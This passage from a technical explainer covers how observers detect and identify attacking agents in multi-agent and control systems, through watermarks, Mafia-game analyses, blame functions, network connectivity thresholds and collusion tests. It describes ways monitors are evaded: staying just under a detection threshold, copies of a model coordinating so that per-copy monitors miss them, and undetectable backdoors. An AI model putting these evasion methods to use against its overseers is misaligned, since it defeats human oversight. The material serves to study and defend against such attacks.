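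A simple model shows how much evidence this gives. Suppose each reading is the sum of the current watermark and some noise, both normally distributed with mean zero, and let r be the variance of the watermark divided by the variance of the noise. During a replay attack, the observer gains an average of

r − ½ ln(1 + r)

nats per step. The table shows how many steps it takes to collect three nats, or odds of about 20 to 1. The watermark makes the readings vary more, and if the operator's costs are proportional to that variance, the first column is also the percentage increase in cost.

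| Extra variance from the watermark | Evidence per step (nats) | Steps to reach 3 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | never |
| 1% | 0.005 | about 600 |
| 10% | 0.052 | about 57 |
| 50% | 0.297 | about 10 |

The watermark reduces control performance even when there is no attack. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, treat choosing a watermark as an optimisation problem that balances control performance against detection. The best watermark depends on how the machine responds to commands, which the operator may not know exactly. Their algorithm learns the machine's response while it is running, and they prove that the resulting watermark converges to the optimal one.

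An attacker who can see some of the live signals is harder to detect. *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* (Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues) shows that passive detection, which only analyses the data it receives, can fail against attackers who know the system and can access some of its inputs and outputs. A watermark can also fail if the attacker reads it. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems* describes an attacker who uses knowledge of the system and some of the live commands and readings to construct believable false readings, and proposes a more robust watermark in response.

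In the simple model, an attacker who sees the whole watermark can add it to fresh noise and leave no evidence. If the watermark has two independent halves, sent through different channels, and the attacker can read only one, the observer can still collect evidence from the other. When the two halves together add 10% to the variance, only the unseen 5% helps the observer, who needs about 117 steps instead of 57 to collect three nats of evidence.

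Watermarking can also work between agents, with the observers themselves taking part in the system. In *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016), several actuators, the components that carry out commands, share a network with several sensors, some of which may report false measurements. The actuators use watermarking to detect the malicious sensors and then stop using their measurements for control.

The same idea applies to the seven-agent mathematics system described earlier, where an observer could mix in problems whose answers it already knew. If an attacker that saved its errors for important questions couldn't tell these test problems from real ones, it would make errors that the observer could detect. If the test problems were easier or worded differently, the attacker could recognize them and answer correctly. The drawback is that the agents use computation on problems nobody needs solved.

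### Who knows who is who

Attackers may know which agents are on their side, while normal agents know only about themselves. The party game Mafia isolates the value of this knowledge. *Mafia* (Braverman, Etesami and Mossel, 2008) analyses a version with R players, M of whom are mafia members who know one another. The other players, the citizens, know only their own roles. In each round, all the players vote to eliminate one player, and then the mafia secretly eliminate a citizen. Each side wins by eliminating everyone on the other side. Everyone knows from the start that attackers are present, so the citizens only have to work out who they are.

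Without special roles, discussion doesn't help the citizens identify the mafia. Mafia members can follow whatever strategy the citizens adopt during the day, so both groups behave the same way in public. The citizens' best strategy is to eliminate someone at random. To do this, all players announce random numbers at the same moment, and the total determines who is eliminated. The choice is random even if only one player actually picks their number at random.

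The mafia can win this game even when they start as a tiny minority. With M mafia members among R players, each vote removes a mafia member with probability M/R, and each round removes two players in total. Braverman and colleagues show that M(M − 1)/R therefore stays constant on average while the game continues. When M is large, this quantity is close to M²/R, so M shrinks roughly in proportion to √R and the mafia's share of the players grows.

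For example, when 100 of 10,000 players remain, a mafia that started with 100 members will have about 10 left, and one that started with 10 will have about one. A mafia that started with 1,000 members will make up half the players when about 400 remain, after which it can control the vote.

Their theorem covers mafias of about η√R members, where η is a fixed positive number. If R is large enough, the mafia's probability of winning lies between two bounds that are strictly between 0 and 1 and depend on η but not on R. The lower bound approaches 1 as η grows, and the upper bound approaches 0 as η shrinks. In simulations, the mafia won half the time when M was about 0.643√R, which is about 64 players in 10,000 or 643 in a million.

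Yao (2008) argues in *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* that such bounds cannot exist, but the argument fixes R and varies η, whereas the theorem fixes η and then takes R large enough. Yao's replacement upper bound is about 0.58 for two citizens and one mafia member, but the mafia win that game with probability 2/3. Yao's lower bound includes a factor that shrinks as the mafia grows, so it does not show that a mafia of order √R keeps a fixed chance of winning in large games.

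Yao also claims to prove a more general conjecture by Braverman and colleagues, that if citizens vote in d out of every r rounds, the two sides are balanced when the mafia has on the order of R^(d/r) members. That proof has the same weakness, but the conjecture is plausible because the average rates of elimination make M shrink in proportion to R^(d/r), just as they give √R when citizens vote in half the rounds. If citizens voted in three out of every four rounds, the balance among 10,000 players would be on the order of 1,000 mafia members instead of 100.

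Adding a detective, who privately learns each round whether one player is in the mafia, changes the game much more. With one detective, the theorem covers mafias of size M = ηR, where η is less than 1/49, about 2% of the players. For large enough R, the probability that the mafia win again lies between two bounds strictly between 0 and 1, and the upper bound approaches 0 as η does. The mafia therefore need a fixed fraction of all the players, instead of a number of order √R, to keep a reasonable chance of winning. The theorem does not give the fraction at which each side has an even chance, and the 1/49 limit is only a requirement of the proof.

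If the mafia's share of the players, η, is below 1/2, the probability that the mafia win approaches 0 as the number of detectives grows.

In Braverman and colleagues' strategy, the detective builds a list of confirmed citizens. Exposing mafia members might not be enough, because a detective can expect to survive at most about R/4 rounds, long enough to find roughly half of the mafia, and the other half could still win. After √η R rounds, the detective sends the encrypted list to everyone on it and asks the players to vote the detective out. The elimination reveals the detective's role, which proves that the list is genuine. The citizens on the list can then coordinate in secret, as the mafia do, and direct every vote at someone who is not on it.

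With 100 mafia members among 10,000 players, the detective collects names for 1,000 rounds and has about an 80% chance of surviving that long. By then, the detective's list should include nearly 800 living citizens, compared with at most 100 mafia members. Without a detective, a mafia of this size would win more often than not.

In *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (Brand, 2026), the detective never has to reveal who they are. The game has one mafia member and one detective, and the mafia win once the others no longer form a majority. The detective lists the other players in random order and gives each player an encrypted share of the list that is useless on its own. The players combine their shares to reveal one name at a time from the front of the list and vote that player out, while the detective investigates from the back. This way, the citizens never vote out someone the detective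 has already cleared.

Brand proves that this strategy is optimal. The mafia's calculated chance of winning is close to 1/n when the number of players n is odd and 1.5/n when it is even, but it is still a conjecture that this holds for all large n. With 101 players, the chance is about 1%, compared with about 12% without a detective.

The strategies depend on secure communication between citizens. Braverman and colleagues assume that players can vote anonymously and exchange private messages. They also give a strategy that needs neither, in which the detective waits until the confirmed citizens are a majority and then publishes their names. This strategy gives the citizens some chance of winning, but that chance doesn't approach certainty as the mafia's share shrinks. Even a mafia of order √R keeps a fixed chance of winning, because it may eliminate the detective before the names are published.

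Brand's proof also depends on having only one mafia member, who can pretend to be a citizen or a detective but not both. With two mafia members, one could pretend to be a citizen and the other a detective, and the optimal strategy is unknown.

Both papers assume that the detective is never wrong. In the example with 10,000 players, the detective would investigate about 10 mafia members in 1,000 rounds. With the 35% miss rate of the six-answer threshold described earlier, about three would end up on the list of trusted citizens. The rest of the mafia would then know whom to eliminate.

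### What each side can compute

Total variation distance describes the best possible test, even if that test would take longer than the age of the universe. Cryptographers use a different standard for observers with limited time. Consider two families of distributions, Pₖ and Qₖ, where k is a security parameter such as the length of a secret key. They are *computationally indistinguishable* if, for every test T that runs in time polynomial in k, the difference

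|Pr[T raises an alarm on a trace from Pₖ] − Pr[T raises an alarm on a trace from Qₖ]|

is negligible, meaning that for every constant c it is smaller than 1/kᶜ once k is large enough. The false alarm and miss rates of any such test then add up to almost 1, even if the total variation distance is also almost 1.

Suppose a program decides which of a million shipping containers to inspect by tossing a fair coin for each. An attacker replaces the coin tosses with the output of a pseudorandom generator, which expands a 128-bit key into a million bits that look random. A smuggler with the key can compute which containers will not be inspected.

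There are 2^1,000,000 possible inspection patterns, and the attacker can produce at most 2^128 of them. An observer with unlimited time could list all of the attacker's patterns and raise the alarm if the observed pattern was on the list. This test would never miss the attacker and would almost never raise a false alarm, but at a trillion keys per second, making the list would take about 10^19 years. If the generator is secure, no efficient test does noticeably better than guessing.

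The observer could prevent this attack by supplying the random bits itself and checking that the program used them. It would then be using a secret against the attacker, as it does with a watermark. Limits on the attacker's computation also help the observer with watermarks, because the attacker can't predict a watermark from a secure generator any better than a truly random one. The encrypted lists in Mafia also work only if the mafia can't break the encryption.

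Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient observer can detect by querying it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that agents can also hide coordination in apparently harmless interaction, even from an observer who sees every message.

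These results do not mean that attackers are generally undetectable. They rely on assumptions that most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved, and an observer who obtains the key can detect the attack at once. They also apply only to attackers who use a suitable construction. An agent that improvises a way to look normal has no such guarantee, because someone may later find a fast test for it.

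### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows how the observer makes decisions can adjust its behaviour to avoid detection. The earlier test that flags an agent with six or more wrong answers out of nine catches 65% of the attackers it was designed for. But an attacker who knows the threshold can get exactly five answers wrong every time and never be caught. A normal agent averages three wrong answers and the original attacker averages six, so the new attacker still makes two-thirds as many extra mistakes as the original.

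The observer could lower the threshold to five, but this would more than triple the false alarm rate, and the attacker could switch to four wrong answers. If the observer saw many sets of nine answers, it could look for agents who always get exactly five wrong, since a normal agent gets exactly five wrong in only about 10% of sets. The attacker would then vary its number of mistakes. Each side's best choice depends on the other's, so this is a game.

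Suppose the observer can run only one check per task. It can check the answers for errors or check how long the work took, and the attacker can either give wrong answers or cause delays. The table shows a made-up probability of catching the attacker in each case.

| | Attacker gives wrong answers | Attacker causes delays |
|---|---|---|
| Observer checks the answers | 90% | 5% |
| Observer checks the time taken | 5% | 60% |

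If the observer always checks the answers and tests its detector only on wrong answers, it will measure a detection rate of 90%. An attacker that knows the observer only checks answers will cause delays instead and be caught 5% of the time. The observer does better by choosing at random, checking the answers on 39% of tasks and the time on 61%. It then catches either attack about 38% of the time, and no other plan guarantees it a higher rate. Knowing these percentages doesn't help the attacker unless it also knows which check the observer will make on the current task.

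Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe *security games*, in which a defender commits to a random plan and the attacker chooses the best response to it. The ARMOR system used this approach at Los Angeles International Airport. Classical versions assume that both sides can calculate their best responses. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest making the models more realistic by lowering each player's score according to how much computation it uses. An observer might then reasonably skip a test that takes a lot of computation.

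The best plan also changes if some attacks do more damage than others. Suppose an undetected wrong answer does three units of harm and an undetected delay does one. If the observer kept the plan above, the attacker would give wrong answers and do about 1.85 units of harm per task on average. By checking answers on 79% of tasks, the observer can limit the average harm to about 0.83 units, whichever attack the attacker chooses. It would then catch only about 17% of delays, so an observer that minimises harm may have a poor detection rate against mild attacks.

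In *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (2019), Yasodharan and Loiseau study games in which the attacker chooses the distribution that generates the observer's data. They prove that these games have equilibria in which the players may randomize their strategies, and that the error rates at equilibrium still shrink exponentially as the observer collects more data. This rate depends on the attacker's options and incentives rather than on one fixed attack, as in the Chernoff–Stein lemma.

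In the two-coin example, the earlier test on 50 answers misses about 1 in 1,200 attackers that are wrong two-thirds of the time. If an attacker can achieve its aim by being wrong half the time, the same test misses about 1 in 4 such attackers.

A detection rate measured on a fixed set of attacks is an average over that set. An attacker who adapts will choose the attack that the detector is worst at catching. If that attack is in the set, its detection rate is at most the average. If it is new, the rate may be much lower, as it was for the illusory attacks described earlier. This is more likely if the developers tuned the detector on the same attacks they used to test it.

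The gap is smaller if the attacker can't learn how the detector works or try out attacks on it. But an attacker who can see which of its actions trigger an alarm can find weaknesses without being told how the detector works. Testing against people or programs that search for weaknesses gives a more realistic estimate, but only of how well the detector does against the attacks they found. A better attacker, or the same one with more time, could lower the detection rate further.

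## Identifying which agent is the attacker

An observer can have strong evidence that a group includes an attacker but no evidence about which agent it is. Suppose the observer sees everything that agents A and B do. Each reports one number, which should be 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, and both report 1. Two normal agents do this once in 10,000 runs. If one of them is an attacker that always reports 1, it happens once in 100 runs. The result is 100 times as likely with this attacker as without one, but it is equally likely whether the attacker is A or B, so the observer can only guess which one it is.

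An observer with a partial view can prove that an agent deviated without being able to tell which one. If agents A and B should always make the same choice and the observer sees only whether their choices match, a mismatch proves that at least one of them deviated, but it is equally consistent with either being the attacker. To identify the attacker, the observer needs evidence that is more likely if one agent attacked than if the other did.

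### Blame functions

Alon, Gunby and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying the Deviator*, asked when an outside observer can name the guilty player after a group fails to reach a target. They define the problem as follows:

- Each of k players has a *prescribed strategy*, which gives the probability of each action after every possible history.
- The *target set* contains the traces that count as success. Players who all follow their prescribed strategies should almost always produce one of these.
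- A *blame function* assigns one player to every trace outside the target set.
- The problem is *δ-testable* if some blame function meets the following standard. Whichever single player deviates, and however it does so, the probability that the group misses the target and an innocent player gets the blame is at most δ.

Their main theorem is that if normal play misses the target with probability less than ε, the problem is δ-testable with

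δ = 2√((k − 1)ε)

| Players | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.20 | no guarantee |

A bound of 0.60 is weak, though better than picking one of the ten players at random after a miss, which would be wrong 90% of the time. To keep δ at 5% with ten players, normal play can miss the target only about once in 14,000 runs. For large groups, Alon and colleagues mention a better method. The observer splits the suspects in half, decides which half contains the attacker, and repeats with that half. This replaces √(k − 1) in the bound with log₂ k, rounded up. With 100 players and ε at 0.0001, the bound falls from 0.20 to 0.14. If normal play has zero probability of missing the target, δ is zero for any number of players.

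The opening example, which comes from the same paper, is consistent with the theorem even though the observer can only guess who attacked. With two players and ε of about 0.0001, δ should be about 0.02, and δ is the probability that a miss occurs *and* the observer accuses the wrong player. If B attacks and the observer always blames A, this happens in only 1% of runs, because B's attack causes a miss only 1% of the time. If an attack causes a miss every time, then with δ = 0.02 the observer names the attacker at least 98% of the time. In general, the chance that an accusation is wrong is at most δ divided by the probability that the attack causes a miss, so the theorem is most useful against attackers who reliably do harm. The example also shows that no general bound for two players could be less than half as large as this one.

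### Why a good rule exists

The square root in the bound comes from a short argument. Suppose first that the observer knows how each player would deviate if it were the attacker. For a trace x, let Lᵢ(x) be the likelihood ratio of player i's deviation to its prescribed strategy. After a miss, the observer blames the player with the largest Lᵢ(x).

Let i be the attacker, and let E be the set of missed traces for which the observer blames an innocent player j. On these traces Lᵢ ≤ Lⱼ. If P is the baseline and Pᵢ is the distribution when i attacks, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

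Pᵢ(E)² = (Σ Lᵢ P)² ≤ (Σ Lᵢ² P)(Σ P) ≤ (Σ Lᵢ Lⱼ P)(Σ P) ≤ P(E)

where all the sums run over E. The last step holds because LᵢLⱼP is the probability of the trace if i and j both deviated, and probabilities add up to at most 1. Since P(E) is less than ε, the observer wrongly blames j with probability at most √ε. Applying the same inequality across all k − 1 innocent players gives √((k − 1)ε).

A real observer doesn't know how the attacker will deviate, so Alon and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which an adversary picks the attacker and its strategy, and a statistician picks whom to blame. The statistician has a good response to every plan the adversary could choose, so by the minimax theorem a single randomised rule works against all of them. Making that rule deterministic introduces the factor of 2 in the bound. The observer therefore needs to know only the prescribed strategies,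 whereas the likelihood-ratio test described earlier also requires the attack's distribution.

This proof shows that a rule exists but doesn't construct it. If the number of rounds is finite, a linear program can find the rule, but the program's size grows doubly exponentially with the number of rounds. Two players who each choose between two actions for ten rounds can produce about a million traces, and there are up to about 2^1,000,000 ways to choose which player to blame for each trace.

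### Two rules that can be written down

Alon and colleagues worked out explicit rules for two problems. In the easier one, "adjacent ones", A chooses 0 or 1 in odd periods and B chooses in even periods. In period n, the player whose turn it is should choose 1 with probability μ/n, for a small μ. The group misses the target if A ever chooses 1 and B chooses 1 in the next period. With μ = 0.01, two normal players have about a 0.00007 probability of missing it.

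After a miss, either player could be at fault. A might have chosen 1 too often, giving an honest B many chances to follow with a 1, or B might have waited for one of A's 1s and copied it. The observer adds up 1/(n + 1) for every odd period n in which A chose 1, then blames A if the total exceeds 1 and B otherwise.

- If A is normal, the total averages about 0.007. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds 1 with probability at most 0.7%, whatever B does.
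- If B is normal, each 1 that A chooses in period n has a probability of μ/(n + 1) of meeting a 1 from B. As long as A's total stays at or below 1, these probabilities add up to at most μ, so B gets the blame at most 1% of the time.

For example, if A chooses 1 in periods 1, 3 and 5, its total is only 0.92, but choosing 1 again in period 7 raises it to 1.04. The rule guarantees an error of at most 1%, compared with about 1.7% from the general theorem.

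The harder problem is a random walk in which a marker starts at position 1 on a line. Agent A moves it on odd turns and agent B on even turns, and each should toss a fair coin to choose left or right. A fair walk eventually reaches 0 with probability 1, so if the marker never gets there, at least one agent is not following a fair coin.

The observer first checks whether either player's moves drift to the right more than a fair coin would allow. An attacker can pass this check by moving in the opposite direction to the honest player's drift. But this keeps the marker fairly close to 0, which the observer can detect using the square of the marker's position. A fair move from position 10 leads to 9 or 11, so the square changes from 100 to 81 or 121, which average 101. Every honest move adds 1 to the square on average, wherever the marker is. If the marker stays close to 0, the attacker's moves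 must be cancelling that growth. The observer therefore compares the two players' effects on the square and blames the player whose moves hold it down.

Over an infinite walk, this rule identifies the attacker with probability 1, but finite walks are harder. The probability that a fair walk hasn't reached 0 after 100 million steps is about 0.00008, so by the general theorem some rule wrongly blames a player at most 1.8% of the time. The explicit rule is much less accurate. For a long walk of N steps, its chance of blaming an honest player is greater than 1/ln N, while the theorem's bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/4). Alon and colleagues leave open whether anyone can write down a better rule, or any rule for a walk in two dimensions.

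### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem allows only one attacker. Alon and colleagues give an example with two, in which A should toss a fair coin to choose between two actions and B should always choose the same one. The group misses the target if B chooses the other action. If both deviate, the observer can easily catch B but can't tell from one round whether A deviated. One attacker could therefore take the blame while the other continues undetected.

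A blame function also has to pick an agent after every miss, even if there was no attacker. With ε = 0.0001, a group of normal agents will miss the target about once in 10,000 runs, and the function will then blame one of them.

The observer must know the prescribed strategies exactly. In the adjacent-ones problem, if A's normal rate of choosing 1 is ten times what the observer believes, the bound on A's chance of being wrongly blamed rises from 0.7% to 7%. An engineer may know the exact strategy of a robot with simple control software, but the operator of a language-model agent usually has only an estimate from past runs.

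The theorem also assumes that the observer sees every action and knows who took it. If one agent can send messages in another's name, the observer may calculate the ratios correctly and still blame the wrong agent.

The observer blames somebody only if the group misses the target. In the random walk, A could ignore its coin and always move left. The marker would reach 0 on the first move, so the group would meet its target and A would escape blame. The target set therefore has to exclude every outcome that the observer considers harmful.

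### Identifying an attacker from a shared signal

Often the observer sees only a signal that depends on several agents' actions. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, used a condition called *pairwise identifiability* for this situation. For each agent, write down the probabilities of the possible signals for each action it could take while the others behave as prescribed, with one row per action. The condition holds for agents i and j if

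rank(rows for i and j together) = rank(rows for i) + rank(rows for j) − 1

The rank is the number of linearly independent rows. The formula subtracts 1 because each agent's rows can produce the distribution for normal behaviour. If the condition holds, no deviation by i gives the same signal distribution as a deviation by j, unless neither changes the distribution.

Suppose two agents, A and B, build a product together, and it passes inspection 90% of the time if both work properly. The pass rate falls to 60% if only A cuts corners and to 50% if only B does. B can imitate A by cutting corners three-quarters of the time, which also gives 60%. Each agent's rows have rank 2, so the condition requires a combined rank of 3, but rows with only two entries, pass and fail, can't have a rank above 2. No pass/fail signal can therefore meet the condition for two agents who can each affect it. The condition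 is stricter than necessary in some cases. If A could only raise the pass rate and B could only lower it, an observer could still tell them apart.

A signal more detailed than pass/fail helps. Suppose that normally 90% of products are good, 5% are late and 5% are faulty. If A cuts corners, the figures are 60%, 35% and 5%, and if B does, they are 60%, 5% and 35%. The combined rank is now 3, so the condition holds. When one agent cuts corners all the time, each product gives an average of 0.58 nats of evidence about which agent it is, so the observer needs five or six products to collect three nats. With the pass/fail signal, more products would not have helped if B was imitating A.

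### Combining what different agents see

Agents can also pool their partial views. Laclau (2012), in *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, studied games on a network where each player's payoff depends on their own actions and those of their neighbours. Players see their own payoffs but not one another's actions, and they can send messages freely, privately or publicly. To sustain cooperation, they have to punish anyone who deviates, which usually requires identifying the deviator.

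Laclau's theorem applies when no two players have the same neighbours, ignoring any link between the two. If the players are patient enough, they can then sustain in equilibrium every outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold it to by punishing it. The set of these outcomes must have full dimension. The theorem also assumes that any change in a player's action changes the payoff of each of its neighbours, so neighbours always notice a deviation. If two players have the same neighbours, cooperation fails for some payoff functions, but not necessarily for all.

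A player who detects a deviation may suspect two neighbours, j and k. If j has a neighbour that k lacks, that neighbour can tell which of them deviated, because its own payoff changed only if j did. It could lie, so the strategies require anyone who deviates to confess in the next round. Every player also publicly lists the players it considers innocent, and anyone on at least two lists is cleared. A liar can't overturn the result if only one player misbehaves at a time.

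Suppose four players stand in a line, 1–2–3–4, and player 2 deviates. Each player lists those it can rule out as the deviator. Player 1 notices that a neighbour deviated, and its only neighbour is player 2, so it lists 1, 3 and 4. Player 3 also notices, but it suspects both its neighbours, so it lists 1 and 3. Player 4 notices nothing and lists 3 and 4. Players 1, 3 and 4 each appear on at least two lists, whereas player 2 appears on at most one, its own, if it lies instead of confessing. Everyone can therefore identify player 2 as the deviator.

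The protocol can't always narrow the suspects to one. If player 1 deviates and doesn't confess, players 3 and 4 can't tell this from a false accusation by player 2, player 1's only neighbour, so players 1 and 2 both remain suspects. The players can still sustain cooperation by punishing both, because no player is a neighbour of both, so nobody has to choose between them. Laclau's result therefore concerns the information needed to deter deviations, which can be less than the information needed to identify the attacker.

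Extra links can make identification harder. If every player is linked to every other, they all notice every deviation, but each one suspects all the others. A circle of four players fails the neighbour condition because players on opposite sides share both their neighbours, but a circle of five meets it.

*Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring* (Berwanger and Ramanujam, 2017) sets the stricter goal that the remaining players reach *common knowledge* of who deviated, meaning that they all know it, all know that they all know it, and so on. They need this to act against the attacker at the same moment.

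Berwanger and Ramanujam studied whether an algorithm could decide, for any such system, whether the players have suitable strategies with finite memory, and construct them if so. They proved that no algorithm can do this for every system if the overall state may be hidden from the players. An algorithm does exist if players always know the state and only one another's actions are hidden. The important unknown is then which player deviated. There are only finitely many possible answers, and the players' uncertainty about it can only shrink. Even when the state is hidden, an engineer might still find strategies by hand for identifying the attacker in a particular system, because the proof only rules out an algorithm that works for every system.

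One example is a network in which each node either beeps or stays silent in every round. A silent node learns only whether at least one neighbour beeped. Identification is impossible if removing a single node could split the network. At least two nodes must witness every deviation, since a lone witness might be lying, and the other nodes must hear about it through at least two separate routes.

### Undetectable and unidentifiable attacks on control systems

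Engineers make the same distinction between detection and identification for machines and networks that follow known equations. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) gives the definitions below, where y(x, u, t) is the sensor readings at time t if the system starts in state x and the attackers inject the signal u. K is the set of components that the attackers control.

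| Type of attack | Condition, for some starting states and all times t | What else could explain the readings |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectable | y(x₁, u_K, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) | A normal run from a different starting state |
| Unidentifiable | y(x_K, u_K, t) = y(x_R, u_R, t) | An attack by a different set R, no larger than K |

An undetectable attack is also unidentifiable, as *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011) points out, because the observer can't tell it from an attack signal of zero. But a detectable attack can still be unidentifiable. When the observer saw only the total spending of the two purchasing agents described earlier, it could detect that one of them had overspent but not which one. The limit on the size of R matters because a larger set could always explain the readings if it consisted of K plus an innocent component that was supposed to have injected nothing.

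These definitions leave out noise, so readings either match exactly or don't. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) shows that an attack is undetectable if and only if it excites only the system's *zero dynamics*, which are internal motions that leave no trace in the readings. For example, if the only sensor measures the distance between two carts, an attacker can push both carts equally without changing the reading. The paper also shows that a detector that checks each moment's readings in isolation can't detect any attack on the system's dynamics, so the observer has to compare readings over time with how the system should evolve.

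### How well connected the network must be

In a *linear consensus network*, each agent holds a number and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of its own number and its neighbours'. A network is m-connected if removing any m − 1 agents leaves the rest connected. *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks* (2010) shows that if a linear consensus network is (2k + 1)-connected, the normal agents can detect and identify k attackers, even if the attackers behave arbitrarily, but they can't identify them if the network is less connected than that.

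The threshold is 2k + 1 because, if only 2k agents separate the observer from the rest of the network, they can split evenly between two accounts of what lies beyond them. Either half could consist of k attackers, so the observer can't tell which account is false. One more independent route would give the true account a majority.

Detecting an attack takes less connectivity than identifying the attacker, because the observer only has to notice the conflict. Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani (2024), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks for Resilient Cooperation of Multi-Robot Systems*, studied networks of robots that adjust their positions relative to their neighbours, where some robots may add harmful movements. They proved that if there are up to k attackers and the network is (k + 1)-connected, the normal robots as a group can detect almost any attack.

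| Attackers | Connectivity for detection (robots) | Connectivity for identification (linear consensus) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 11 |

In a k-connected network, every agent has at least k neighbours. Seven agents that are all linked to one another form a 6-connected network, so by these thresholds they could detect up to five attackers but identify at most two. The comparison is only approximate because the two results use different models. The robot result is qualified with "almost" because special attacks that use the zero dynamics can still stay hidden. Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani note that constructing such an attack requires advance knowledge of the whole system, which no robot in their model has.

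Earlier work required this level of connectivity at every moment, which is unrealistic for moving robots with unreliable radio links. Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani instead count a link if it is active for at least a minimum share of every time window. Three robots might therefore form a usable triangle even if only one of the three links works at a time.

Each robot uses the positions of robots up to two links away to predict how its neighbours should move. It compares each neighbour's measured movement with the prediction and disconnects from those it identifies as malicious. If the network is (k + 1)-connected over the time window, the remaining robots stay connected after k attackers are removed. But the method doesn't address robots that misreport their own positions or send different information to different neighbours. A robot that departs from its predicted movement while sending believable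 false positions could therefore escape detection.

### Relying on trusted neighbours

A bad message may come from a bad agent or from a normal agent whose message someone altered in transit. In *A Unified Attack Detection Strategy for Multi-Agent Systems*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to tell these cases apart in systems such as a line of connected vehicles following a leader.

Each vehicle sends two copies of its state with different secret watermarks. The receiver removes the watermarks and measures the KL divergence between the copies. A large divergence means somebody tampered with the channel. If the channel is clean, the receiver checks whether the gap between its own state and the sender's is shrinking as fast as it should. If it isn't, the receiver treats the sender as the attacker.

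If the channel is compromised, the receiver can't judge the sender directly. Instead, it accepts the judgement of a trusted neighbour, which must have passed both tests and have a clean channel from the sender. Suppose each vehicle receives data from at most L bad agents and over at most P compromised channels. Gao and colleagues prove that the method works if at least L + P + 1 two-step paths connect any two neighbouring vehicles, because at least one path must then be free of attackers.

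With no compromised channels, this comes to L + 1 paths, compared with the 2L + 1 they report for an earlier two-step method. Two bad agents would therefore require three paths instead of five. Testing neighbours directly reduces the number of paths because one reliable witness is then enough.

Gao and colleagues also want to avoid disconnecting normal agents. Some common defences ignore any neighbour with an extreme value, which can exclude normal agents and leave the network with fewer links. Their test allows bad behaviour that doesn't stop the vehicles from converging. A tolerance parameter sets how far a vehicle may stray, and raising it reduces false alarms but misses more attackers.

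The proof assumes that the tests for tampering and bad behaviour give the right answers, and it counts an agent as bad only if its state strays too far. An attacker that drives normally and lies only when another vehicle asks for its verdict would therefore pass both tests and qualify as a trusted neighbour. It could then clear a guilty vehicle or get an innocent one blamed.

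## Attackers who coordinate

Attackers who work together can arrange their behaviour so that none of them looks unusual when examined alone. Suppose agents A and B should each toss a fair coin every round and act on the result. Instead, A tosses its coin and B copies the outcome. Each agent's record is still a sequence of fair, independent tosses, so no test of either record alone beats guessing. Comparing the two records can reveal the copying, because they match in every round, while two independent fair coins would match only half the time on average.

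An observer that compares the agents' records needs about ten rounds to detect the coordination. If it raises the alarm only when all ten rounds match, its false alarm rate is 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1024, and it never misses this attack. Each match gives ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of evidence. Subtler coordination takes longer to detect. If the agents match in only 60% of rounds, each round gives about 0.02 nats on average, and the observer needs about 150 rounds to collect three nats.

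This kind of coordination can be seen only in the joint trace, the record of what all the agents did in the same rounds. Comparing agents two at a time may miss it. For example, if agents A and B toss fair coins and agent C always picks the side that makes the total number of heads even, any two of the three look like independent fair coins. The coordination can be detected only by comparing all three records together.

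An observer who doesn't know which agents are working together therefore has many groups to check. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) counts 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more among n agents, which is 11 for four agents and about a million for twenty. Testing a million groups raises the alarm threshold by about 14 nats, which takes 20 more rounds of perfect matching to reach. The extra rounds are manageable, but the computation soon becomes impractical, because sixty agents form about 10¹⁸ groups.

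Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call security in multi-agent systems "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. Makins and colleagues (2026) showed this with an attack split across several copies of a model. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) reports that the attack got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together.

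A match between A's and B's moves doesn't show who is guilty. If B acts after seeing A's move, B can produce every match by itself. An observer could use the single-deviator theorem described earlier to blame B, but the trace is the same whether or not A agreed to be copied.

### Innocent matches between copies of one model

The ten-match test assumes that honest agents act independently, but copies of one model often won't. Two copies that read the same message may reach the same conclusion without coordinating. If honest copies match 90% of the time, the chance that they match ten times in a row is 35%, which raises the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 35%. The observer would need 66 straight matches to bring it back to about 0.1%.

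Rose and colleagues encountered this problem in pairs of agents that reviewed each other's work. A bug limited the length of the agents' messages, so neither could send enough of its work for the other to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, the researchers counted at least one agent as colluding, but a language model that read the agents' explanations found stated reasoning about collusion in only two of those rounds. The researchers leave open whether the agents colluded or just judged badly. Both agents ran on the same kind of model and faced the same bug, so a shared cause could explain a lot of the mutual approval.

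Shuffling the records can separate some shared causes from collusion. Suppose two copies, A and B, answer yes-or-no questions. On half the questions each copy says yes with probability 90%, and on the other half with probability 10%. Honest copies answer independently and match on 82% of questions. Colluding copies say yes just as often on each question but always match. The observer repeats every question in several runs and compares three ways of pairing A's answers with B's.

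| Pairing of A's and B's answers | Honest copies match | Colluding copies match |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, same run | 82% | 100% |
| Same question, different runs | 82% | 82% |
| Different questions chosen at random | 50% | 50% |

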